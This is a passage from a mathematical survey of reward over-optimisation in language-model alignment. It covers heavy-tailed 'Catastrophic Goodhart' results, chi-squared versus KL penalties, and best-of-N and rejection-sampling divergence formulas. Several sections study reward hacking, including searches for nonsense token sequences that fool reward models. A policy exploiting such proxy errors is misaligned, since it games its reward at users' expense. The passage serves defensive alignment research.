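| 10⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 10¹⁶ | 15,000 |

If this is a proxy reward and the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the average true reward changes by at most the TV. In the last row, the proxy average rises by 15,000, but users would notice almost no difference. Unlike TV and KL, chi-squared becomes very large.

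Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(st) times that probability goes to infinity for every s > 0. For any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean, and any M and ε above zero, they show that some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL from the base below ε. They extend the theorem to language model policies, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

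They also prove a converse. If the reward is light-tailed, a bound on KL bounds the average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed but the true reward is unbounded, optimising the proxy may work very well. For example, if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, lowering the temperature raises the average true reward without limit.

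Best-of-N cannot carry out the construction at any practical N. In the table's first row, the new policy makes rewards of at least 10⁴ about 10¹⁰ times as likely. Best-of-1,000 can make them at most 1,000 times as likely, so their probability would still be at most one in a billion.

### Evidence from real reward models

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but they consider the Llama texts more relevant because a real base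 policy does not write random tokens.

Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the authors also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that returned the best sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL of 13.35 from Llama and an average reward less than 0.03 higher, whereas a catastrophic case would combine a small KL with a large increase in reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the authors warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

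Light tails are not enough to make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found true reward falling under strong optimisation even though reward models seem light-tailed, and they suspect that errors and true quality are not independent. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple case in which best-of-N fails with normally distributed scores. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Best-of-2 then improves accuracy, yet at large N the winner is usually a wrong answer. The paper estimates the crossover at

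N ≈ exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this is about 260.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply to Kwa and colleagues by replacing KL with Rényi divergence. They assume that the probability of a reward beyond t falls at least as fast as a multiple of exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. This includes heavy tails when θ is below 1, but excludes power laws like the one in the table. They bound the gain in expected reward by

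C(2^(1/θ) (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the reward's scale and c depends only on α and θ. The bound does not shrink to zero with D_α, so it is of little use for small changes. There the chi-squared inequality does better, and it also covers power laws with a finite variance. For large changes Zhang and colleagues' bound is far tighter, because it grows like a power of D_α, whereas √χ² grows exponentially with D_2.

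They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a proxy reward, with a stronger reward model standing in for true quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. The score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw a similar contrast when they trained a policy to find nonsensical token sequences that a real reward model scores too highly.

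These experiments are weaker evidence for Rényi penalties than they appear from the curves. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. The power transformation would have no effect on best-of-N, since it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

### Chi-squared or KL as a penalty

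The main argument for chi-squared concerns how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the base policy, so its error is small on average there. Let e(y) be the error on response y, and ε² the average of e(y)² under the base policy. Cauchy–Schwarz gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[x |e|] ≤ √((1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)) × ε²).

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build their argument around a version of this inequality, with chi-squared defined to include an extra factor of ½. 1 + χ² is the average density ratio under the new policy, a common measure of coverage. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same factor √(1 + χ²) for reward-model error, even though they study training with a KL penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues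 show that no inference-time method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case.

With a KL penalty of weight λ and rewards between 0 and R, the tilted policy can multiply a response's probability by a factor of order exp(R/λ). Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that a penalty combining chi-squared and KL limits this factor to order 1 + R/λ. When R/λ = 10, exp(R/λ) is about 22,000 and 1 + R/λ is 11.

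An example with four responses and a dataset of n comparisons illustrates the difference. A safe response has base probability ½ and true reward ½. Two rare responses each have base probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The last response has the remaining probability and reward 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward model may swap their rewards.

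With n = 10 and λ = 0.1, the policy tilted by the mistaken reward puts probability 0.937 on the bad rare response, and its true expected reward is 0.032. The combined penalty limits that probability to 0.259 and gives a true expected reward of 0.364, compared with 0.300 for the base policy. If each method uses its best λ, the gap narrows, with a true expected reward of 0.335 for the tilted policy and 0.373 for the combined penalty. In a more elaborate example in the paper, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that aims at the tilted policy, fails at every λ.

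The paper's method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It keeps a KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that lets DPO work without a separate reward model. Any positive weight on the KL term is enough for the guarantee. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also keeps KL when it adds a chi-squared penalty.

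Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared by another route. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ > 0 under the base policy. Measuring each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

This holds because the standardised proxy equals ρ times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error with mean 0 and variance 1. By the variance bound, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². For the tilted policy in the three-response example, the proxy gain is 0.607 standard deviations, so the true reward cannot have fallen if the correlation ρ is above 0.38.

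For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its individual choices. The two versions are the same for single chatbot responses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

In their experiments, the difference was much smaller than one might expect from the theory. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the median score over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, although the chi-squared runs varied less. In their pandemic simulator, the best penalised result came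 from a KL penalty.

KL also has theoretical support. If no density ratio exceeds 100, chi-squared is at most about 27 times KL, because the ratio of their penalties grows with x and is 9,801/361.5 at x = 100. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses a similar inequality to show that a policy that nearly maximises the KL-penalised objective still covers the responses that the optimal policy favours. The constant in this guarantee grows roughly like exp(2R/λ), so the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty λ falls.

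Huang, Zhan and colleagues' argument also concerns training on a fixed dataset. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that collects new feedback during training. It proves, without assuming good coverage, that when a KL penalty is used, the learner's total shortfall grows only logarithmically. Improving the reward model may matter more than either choice. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty helped greatly with an ordinary proxy, but policies did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to avoid overestimates.

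The case for chi-squared is therefore strongest when a fixed reward model is unreliable on rare responses and the policy can make those responses much more common. When density ratios stay moderate, a well-tuned KL penalty gives similar protection.

| Measure | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Change in the probability of any set, and in any reward of known range | Large relative increases in rare responses |
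| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | TV, and the gain in a sub-Gaussian reward | Loss of uncommon behaviour, and gains in heavy-tailed rewards |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | TV, and how rare the base policy's behaviours can become | New behaviour that the base policy never shows |
| Chi-squared | Change in any reward with finite variance under the base, and reward-model error | Complete loss of uncommon behaviour |
| Rényi, order α | Average size of rewards with a finite moment of order α/(α − 1) | Complete loss of uncommon behaviour |
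| Hockey-stick, E_M | Probability in excess of M times the base | Any increase up to M-fold, and most losses |
| Maximum density ratio | Relative increase in any set's probability or any non-negative cost | Losses, and how often the largest ratio occurs |

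## How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

For most policies, a developer can only estimate these divergences from samples, but best-of-N is an exception if no two draws ever have the same score. Every f-divergence between best-of-N and the base policy then depends only on N, not on the language model, the prompt or the reward model. Under this condition, even a scorer that measured only response length would give the same divergences.

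### The density ratio without ties

The *reward rank* U of a response y is the F(y) of the earlier formula, the fraction of base-policy responses that score no higher. Suppose that two independent draws never tie, which also means that the base policy never writes the same response twice. Then

π_N(y) / π_ref(y) = N U(y)^(N−1).

Any of the N candidates could be y, which gives the factor N. The other N − 1 candidates must all score lower than y, and each does so with probability U(y). The general formula for the ratio, a sum of N terms, gives the same result because F⁻ now equals F and every term is U^(N−1).

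Under the base policy, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, since a tenth of responses rank in the bottom tenth, and likewise for any other fraction. Balasundaram and Rameshwar give the simplest example, in which a response is a uniform random number y between 0 and 1 and larger numbers score higher. Best-of-N then returns the largest of N such numbers, which has density N y^(N−1).

Averaging a function of the density ratio over base-policy responses therefore means averaging over a uniform rank:

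D_f(π_N ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀¹ f(N u^(N−1)) du.

Best-of-16 sampling multiplies a response's probability under the base policy by 16 at the top of the ranking, by 1 at rank 0.831, and by 1/2,048 at the median. It therefore makes the top 17% of responses more common and the rest rarer.

### Closed forms

For KL divergence, we need the average of log N + (N − 1) log U over winning responses. The winner's rank is below u when all N candidates rank below u, which has probability u^N. It follows that U^N is uniform for the winner. The logarithm of a uniform number averages −1, so log U averages −1/N and

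KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

In the other direction, log U averages −1 over base-policy responses, so KL(π_ref ‖ π_N) = N − 1 − log N. The average squared ratio is N²/(2N − 1), and subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared divergence of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

Best-of-N raises the probability of responses ranked above u* = N^(−1/(N−1)), the point where the density ratio is 1. The remaining responses have total probability u* under the base policy and (u*)^N under best-of-N, so the total variation is u* − (u*)^N.

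| Measure | Formula | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)) | 0.250 | 0.472 | 0.779 | 0.945 | 0.992 |
| KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) | log N − (N−1)/N | 0.193 | 0.636 | 1.835 | 3.615 | 5.909 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π_N) | N − 1 − log N | 0.307 | 1.614 | 12.2 | 94.4 | 992 |
| Chi-squared | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 0.33 | 1.29 | 7.26 | 49.3 | 499 |
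| Maximum density ratio | N | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |

Mroueh derives all of these except the maximum ratio, along with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π_N ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) log(N^α / (α(N − 1) + 1)).

The hockey-stick divergence, for M between 1 and N, is

E_M(π_N ‖ π_ref) = 1 − M + M (1 − 1/N) (M/N)^(1/(N−1)).

With N = 100 and M = 10 this is 0.672, so capping each response at ten times its base-policy probability would remove about two thirds of best-of-100's probability.

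### The same N on different scales

As N grows, TV levels off just below 1, KL grows like log N, and chi-squared grows like N/2. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises TV by only 0.047 and KL by 2.3, while chi-squared becomes ten times as large.

The difference between KL and chi-squared follows from the distribution of the winner's rank, U. Since U^N is uniform between 0 and 1, the winner's density ratio at large N is roughly N times a uniform number on that interval. The logarithm of that product averages log N − 1, which is close to the KL, while the product itself averages N/2, which is close to 1 + χ².

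KL(π_ref ‖ π_N) grows even faster, like N, because it averages over the base policy's responses, most of which best-of-N has nearly eliminated.

Whether a given N counts as a small change therefore depends on the measure. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.8 nats (a nat is the unit of KL when using natural logarithms). In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reported that reinforcement learning, in tasks such as summarisation, could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. By that standard, best-of-16 applies little optimisation, and reaching 10 nats with best-of-N would take about 60,000 samples.

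Best-of-16 is already very different from the base policy in TV. A tester who knows both policies can tell which one produced a single response 89% of the time. But best-of-16 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 16 in a million, which many developers would consider acceptable.

The largest N allowed by a divergence limit depends on which divergence is used. A KL limit of 2 allows N up to 19, while a chi-squared limit of 2 allows N up to 5. A TV limit of 0.5 allows N up to 4.

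TV for best-of-N can also be computed directly instead of being bounded using KL. At N = 16, the exact TV without ties is 0.779, while Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.958 and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives 0.917.

### A formula mistaken for an equality

For several years, researchers used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL of best-of-N from the base policy. A footnote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives this formula for calculating the KL analytically. The paper compared best-of-N with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. At the same average reward, human labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the original model in KL.

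*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) used the formula to report a KL of 3.17 for best-of-64. The same table column also includes KLs estimated from samples, such as 0.55 for a model fine-tuned on human summaries.

OpenAI attached the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model never strictly meets this condition, because it chooses from a finite vocabulary at each step and gives positive probability to every finished response it can write.

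Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, scored 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the worse one only if all N draws are that response, which has probability 2^(−N). The KL is therefore

log 2 − h(2^(−N)), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

When the base policy has two equally likely responses, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693. The formula log N − (N − 1)/N overestimates it. At N = 4 the true value is 0.459 and the formula gives 0.636. At N = 1,000 the true value is 0.693 and the formula gives 5.909. Once best-of-N returns the better response almost every time, drawing more samples barely changes its output distribution.

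The correction does not overturn comparisons that favoured best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues point out that the real trade-off between reward and KL is at least as good as the published curves show. In the summarisation study, for example, best-of-N was no farther from the original model than the formula gives, so the conclusion that PPO had moved farther still holds. Later work, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, lists the formula as an upper bound.

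### Why the formulas are upper bounds

Beirami and colleagues prove the KL bound by adding up the error for each response, assuming finitely many responses with distinct scores. Mroueh's proof covers every f-divergence, allows ties, and does not need a finite set of responses. Mroueh generates both policies' responses by the same procedure from different random numbers.

1. Take a number u between 0 and 1, and find the score at that quantile of the base policy's scores. For example, u = 0.5 gives the median score.
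2. Draw a response from the base policy's responses with that score.

This procedure produces a response from the base policy if u is a uniform random number. It produces a best-of-N response if u is the largest of N such numbers, because a larger u never gives a lower score, so the largest number gives the highest of the N scores.

The two inputs have a density ratio of N u^(N−1), so the f-divergence between them is exactly the integral above. Applying the same procedure to both inputs cannot increase an f-divergence. Therefore

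D_f(π_N ‖ π_ref) ≤ ∫₀¹ f(N u^(N−1)) du.

Mroueh's proof uses exponential random variables instead of uniform ones, which doesn't change the result. The same argument applies to Rényi divergence.

The bound is an equality if u can be recovered from the response, as it can when scores are continuous and every response has its own score. Otherwise, many values of u lead to the same response. In the two-response example, every u below ½ gives the worse response and every u above ½ gives the better one. Best-of-N strongly favours u = 0.99 over u = 0.51, but this preference has no effect on which response is returned because both values give the better one.

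Counting candidates is another way to see the loss. If the winning response has t copies among the other N − 1 candidates, treating every occurrence as a separate winner would count the same outcome t + 1 times. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore divide by t + 1, which makes the density ratio smaller than it would be without repeats.

The table compares the formulas at N = 4 with the exact values in two small examples. One is the earlier three-response example, with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

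| Measure at N = 4 | Formula | Three responses | Two equal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.472 | 0.292 | 0.438 |
| KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) | 0.636 | 0.445 | 0.459 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π_N) | 1.614 | 0.914 | 0.725 |
| Chi-squared | 1.286 | 0.883 | 0.766 |
| Maximum density ratio | 4 | 3.439 | 1.875 |

### When the formula is close

The KL formula is accurate when the N candidates are unlikely to include repeats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are the same response. This bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the candidates.

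If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 for best-of-16. For best-of-1,000 the bound is about 2, which is too large to be useful. To guarantee an error below 0.01 at N = 1,000, δ must be about five in a billion or less.

The formula fails when N is large enough for the top-scoring response to appear repeatedly among the samples. If that response has base probability ε, its density ratio is at most 1/ε. The density ratio rises with the score, so no other response has a larger one. KL is an average of log density ratios, so it is at most log(1/ε), while the formula keeps growing like log N. Beirami and colleagues show that the error grows at least as fast as log(Nε) to leading order.

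Between these extremes, KL can rise in steps. In one of their examples, the best of five responses has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. By N = 100, best-of-N mostly returns the second-best response, and the KL is about 1.41, compared with 3.615 from the formula. The KL stays near 1.41 until N approaches 10,000, when the best response starts to appear regularly, and then climbs towards log 10,000 ≈ 9.21.

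Real prompts differ in the same way. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a few hand-picked prompts. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true KL by around N = 20. Exact repeats are much less likely for an essay or a story. The formula is an upper bound for each prompt and therefore for the average over prompts, but a test set with many short factual questions could have a much smaller average KL than the formula gives.

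### How tie-breaking affects the distance

Tied scores between different texts can also limit how far best-of-N moves from the base policy. Suppose a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the base policy is right 10% of the time, and best-of-N picks at random among the correct candidates. Even if each individual text is extremely rare, best-of-N can at most restrict the base policy to correct answers, which multiplies the probability of each one by 10. The KL therefore never exceeds log 10 ≈ 2.303.

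Returning the first correct candidate generated has the same effect as choosing at random among the correct ones, because the N draws are independent and come from the same policy.

Now suppose the system returns the correct candidate that comes first alphabetically. This rule, with a similar one for wrong answers, ranks all texts without ties. If exact repeats are rare, the KL follows the formula again and reaches 5.909 at N = 1,000, compared with 2.303 for random tie-breaking. The extra movement away from the base policy does not improve accuracy. A preference for the shortest correct answer would have a similar effect wherever lengths differ. When scores often tie, picking at random is the better default for a developer who wants to stay close to the base policy.

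### How tight the reward bounds are

Because the distances have closed forms, we can compare the gain in expected reward that each general bound allows with the actual gain. If the reward is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ, best-of-16 raises its average by 1.77σ. The sub-Gaussian bound, √(2σ² KL), allows 1.92σ, which is about 8% too high. The bound is similarly close at other values of N, which fits Mroueh's explanation of why experimenters saw proxy reward rise in proportion to √KL.

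If the reward is instead uniform between 0 and 1, its average under best-of-N is N/(N + 1), so the gain over the base policy is N/(N + 1) − ½. The table compares this gain with three bounds, using a variance of 1/12, which is also the smallest valid σ² in the sub-Gaussian bound.

| N | Normal reward: gain / σ | Normal reward: KL bound / σ | Uniform reward: gain | KL bound | TV bound | Chi-squared bound |
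|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 0.300 | 0.326 | 0.472 | 0.327 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 0.441 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 0.490 | 0.776 | 0.945 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.438 | 0.499 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 6.45 |

For the uniform reward, the chi-squared bound on the gain is exact at N = 2, because the density ratio 2U is linear in the reward. At N = 100 the bound is 2.03, even though the reward cannot exceed 1.

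The TV bound at N = 100 is 0.945, nearly twice the actual gain of 0.490. The gain would reach the bound if a judge accepted only the top 4.5% of the base policy's responses, ranked by the selection score, because best-of-100 would raise the acceptance rate from 4.5% to 99.0%.

### Win rate

The win rate against the base policy, which Sriraman and Block prefer to expected reward, also has a simple formula when there are no ties:

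win rate of best-of-N = N/(N + 1).

Best-of-N beats a single response from the base policy with probability N/(N + 1). Suppose we draw N + 1 responses from the base policy, using one as the opponent and giving the other N to best-of-N. Each response is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N + 1). Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time, best-of-16 94.1%, and best-of-100 99.0%. These figures assume that the judge uses the selection score. A judge who ranks responses differently cannot give best-of-N a higher win rate.

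With ties, N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on best-of-N's win rate. The win rate counts a tie as half a win for each side, but if the opponent and several of best-of-N's candidates share the highest score, picking a winner at random among them would give the opponent less than half a chance. Best-of-4's win rate is 0.717 in the three-response example and 0.719 in the two-response example, instead of 0.800.

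Beirami and colleagues show that, as N grows, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is again the base probability of the top response. For a checker that marks answers right or wrong, ε is the base policy's accuracy. If the base policy is right 90% of the time, best-of-100 almost always returns a correct answer, but its win rate is only 0.55 because most comparisons are ties.

Best-of-N's win rate is close to the highest possible for its KL. Without ties, a response of rank U beats a base-policy response with probability U, so a policy's win rate is its average U. The best policy at a given KL is therefore the tilted policy with U as the reward. At best-of-4's KL of 0.636, the tilted policy wins 80.4% of the time and best-of-4 wins 80.0%. At best-of-16's KL, the tilted policy wins 94.13% of the time and best-of-16 wins 94.12%.

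Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with *rewind-and-repeat*, which keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score. If a single draw succeeds with probability w, rewind-and-repeat needs 1/w draws on average, has a KL of log(1/w), and wins with probability 1 − w/2. Best-of-N is better when KL is limited. At the same KL as best-of-16, rewind-and-repeat wins slightly less often, 92.0% of the time, though it uses only 6.3 draws on average. When average computation is the limit, rewind-and-repeat is better. With an average of 16 draws, it wins 96.9% of the time, more often than best-of-16, but its KL is 2.77 instead of 1.84.

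## How closely sampling can reproduce a target policy

As N grows, best-of-N moves steadily away from the base policy, but its distance from a target policy can fall before it rises. In the three-response example, with the tilted policy at λ = 1 as the target, the TV between best-of-N and the target is 0.188 at N = 1, 0.109 at N = 2, 0.091 at N = 3, 0.104 at N = 4 and 0.293 at N = 8. For very large N, best-of-N returns response C almost every time, whereas the target returns it with probability 0.277, so the TV tends to 0.723.

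As N grows, best-of-N overshoots every tilted policy with a fixed temperature. Its probability concentrates on the top-scoring response, and the TV approaches the target's total probability for all the other responses. When a prompt allows many good answers, the top-scoring one is usually rare under the target, so this limit is close to 1.

Best-of-4 misses the target because it always picks the highest-scoring candidate, not because it draws too few. C appears among four candidates 34.4% of the time. A selection rule that used the target's probabilities could return C about 80% of those times and otherwise choose between A and B at suitable odds, which would reproduce the target exactly.

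### Rejection sampling

Block and Polyanskiy ask how many independent draws from the base policy are needed for some selection rule to return a response whose distribution is within TV ε of the target. The rule may use any property of the candidates and choose at random, but it must return one of them. They show that a modified form of rejection sampling is close to the best possible rule.

Let x(y) be the density ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y), and let M be a number that x never exceeds. The basic method has three steps.

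1. Draw N candidates from the base policy.
2. Accept each candidate y with probability x(y)/M, independently of the others.
3. Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, return one of the candidates at random.

The probability of drawing y and then accepting it is π_ref(y) × x(y)/M = π*(y)/M. This is proportional to π*(y), so an accepted response follows the target distribution exactly. Each draw is accepted with probability 1/M, so all N are rejected with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most e^(−N/M). The TV from the target is at most this probability, so M log(1/ε) draws are enough to bring it down to ε.

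For a tilted policy, the acceptance probability simplifies to exp((r(y) − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Computing it therefore requires r_max but not the constant Z. In the three-response example, M is 2.77, and the sampler always accepts C, accepts B 36.8% of the time and accepts A 13.5% of the time. The probability that it rejects all ten draws is 0.011, so the TV is at most 0.011. The actual TV is 0.003, because even a rejected candidate is often a response the target could have returned.

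Setting r_max higher than necessary wastes draws. If the developer knew only that rewards never exceed 4, M would be 20.4, and ten draws would all fail 61% of the time.

Rejection sampling also works for targets that don't involve a reward. For example, if the target is the base policy with all responses containing profanity removed, the method returns the first candidate without a curse word.

Sometimes the largest ratio is enormous or infinite. Block and Polyanskiy then choose a smaller M and reject every response whose ratio is above it. This truncation adds a second source of error, the target probability of the discarded responses:

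TV ≤ π*(x > M) + exp(−N × π*(x ≤ M)/M).

Raising M shrinks the first term but makes each acceptance rarer, so the second term needs more draws.

### What each divergence says about the number of draws

A bound on a divergence helps because it limits how often the target produces a response with a large ratio x. Under the target policy, x is nonnegative and averages 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref), so by Markov's inequality it exceeds M with probability at most (1 + χ²)/M. Setting M = 2(1 + χ²)/ε makes the truncation error at most ε/2.

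KL is the average of log x under the target, so a similar argument shows that log x exceeds KL/ε with probability about ε. M then has to be about exp(KL/ε).

Block and Polyanskiy's theorem covers every f-divergence at once. Write f so that both its value and its slope are zero at x = 1. Then N draws are enough if N is at least 2 and

N ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) × log(2/ε) × (f′)⁻¹(4D_f(π* ‖ π_ref)/ε),

where (f′)⁻¹(s) is the ratio at which the slope of f reaches s. The faster the slope grows, the fewer draws the theorem requires. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants, including the constants inside the exponential.

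| What is known about the target | Draws that are enough for TV ε |
|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio M | M |
| Chi-squared | χ²/ε |
| Rényi divergence of order α | e^(D_α) × ε^(−1/(α−1)) |
| KL(π* ‖ π_ref) | exp(KL/ε) |
| TV of δ from the base | No finite number if ε is below δ |

Halving ε doubles the number of samples needed for chi-squared but squares it for KL. With a KL of 1, exp(KL/ε) is about 22,000 at ε = 0.1 and about 485 million at ε = 0.05. These sample counts are for the worst target with the given divergence, and many targets need far fewer.

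If the target is within δ of the base policy in total variation, a single draw from the base is already within δ of the target. This bound alone doesn't guarantee that more draws will do better, because the target could place probability δ on responses the base policy never produces. In that case, no number of draws brings the error below δ.

### The lower bound and coverage

Any selection rule can return y only if y is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × π_ref(y). So the density ratio between the rule's output and the base policy never exceeds N, whether the rule is best-of-N or something far more elaborate. The rule cannot supply whatever probability the target has in excess of N times the base, and the hockey-stick divergence measures exactly that excess. Hence

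TV ≥ E_N(π* ‖ π_ref).

Block and Polyanskiy use this to build hard cases. Suppose one kind of response has probability ε/N under the base policy and 2ε under the target. The excess is 2ε − N × ε/N = ε, so N draws cannot bring the TV below ε.

For example, suppose the base policy asks a clarifying question in one of every 100,000 responses, and the target asks one in 2% of responses. With 1,000 draws, every selection rule has a TV of at least 0.01 from the target, even though the KL between target and base is only 0.13. Chi-squared is 40. Cases like this require N to be at least ½ exp(KL/(2ε)) to reach a TV of at most ε, so a guarantee based on KL alone cannot avoid the exponential.

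The hard case changes with N, but another of their theorems shows that a single target can stay hard as N grows, under a mild condition on the divergence. For KL, it implies that some fixed target with a finite KL from its base has an error that falls only about as fast as 1/log N.

Sriraman and Block connect the hockey-stick divergence to *coverage*, which they define at level M as

Cov_M = π*(x ≥ M),

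the probability that the target returns a response at least M times as likely as under the base. Despite the name, a small value means that the base policy covers the target well. E_M is never larger than Cov_M, because it subtracts M times the base probability of the same responses. It is also at least half of Cov_2M, since a response with a ratio above 2M has at least half of its target probability in excess of M times the base.

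These inequalities nearly determine how many draws it takes to approximate a target. If Cov_2N is above 2ε, no rule using N draws gets within ε of the target. If Cov_M is at most ε/2, truncated rejection sampling gets within ε using M draws times a logarithmic factor. A divergence is useful here only for what it implies about coverage.

Coverage also gives a rule of thumb for how many draws are too few. Under the target, the log ratio has mean KL. If it exceeds that mean about half the time, about half of the target's responses have a ratio of at least e^KL, and with ½e^KL draws the TV from the target is at least ¼. For a target 10 nats from the base, about 11,000 draws are therefore far too few to imitate it closely.

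### Results that call best-of-N near-optimal

Several papers describe best-of-N as almost optimal, or as equivalent to the tilted policy in a limit. The target in those papers changes with N, so their results don't conflict with a TV that tends to 0.723.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compare best-of-N with the rank-tilted policy, which has the highest win rate at each KL divergence from the base. The rank-tilted policy reweights the base by exp(cU), where U is the reward rank and c grows with the allowed KL. They assume that rewards are continuous, so ties never happen, and that the reward used for selection also determines which response wins. At the same KL, best-of-N's win rate is less than one percentage point below the rank-tilted policy's, and the gap is largest at N = 2.

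Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a policy with nearly the same expected reward as the tilted policy also has a similar distribution, provided its KL from the base is no larger than the tilted policy's. If its expected reward is at most η lower, its KL from the tilted policy is at most η/λ. This follows from the identity behind the tilted policy, because the KL-penalised objective falls short of its maximum by λ times the policy's KL from the tilted policy.

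At N = 4, the matching rank-tilted policy has c = 4.92, or a temperature of 0.20. Its win rate is 0.004 higher than that of best-of-4, so best-of-4 has a KL of 4.92 × 0.004 ≈ 0.020 from it. The TV, calculated directly, is 0.068, much larger than the difference in win rate. At N = 16 the KL is only 0.002, but the temperature of the matching policy has fallen to 0.059. This temperature keeps falling as N grows, so best-of-N does not converge to any one rank-tilted policy.

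For best-of-N to exactly match a policy tilted by the raw reward, Balasundaram and Rameshwar require the reward to have the form b + s log U, for some constants b and s > 0. The tilted policy's weights are then proportional to U^(s/λ) and best-of-N's to U^(N−1), so the two agree when the temperature λ is s/(N − 1), which again falls as N rises. With d equally likely responses instead of a continuum, and N of at least 4, they find a KL of about N/(8(N − 2)d²), which is 0.000025 for N = 4 and d = 100.

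Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence per token of the best-of-N policy from the tilted policy, KL(π_N ‖ π*)/m, tends to zero as the response length m grows. They assume that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution, that the reward is a sum over tokens, and that N = e^(mδ), where mδ is the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, with rewards that add up over neighbouring positions.

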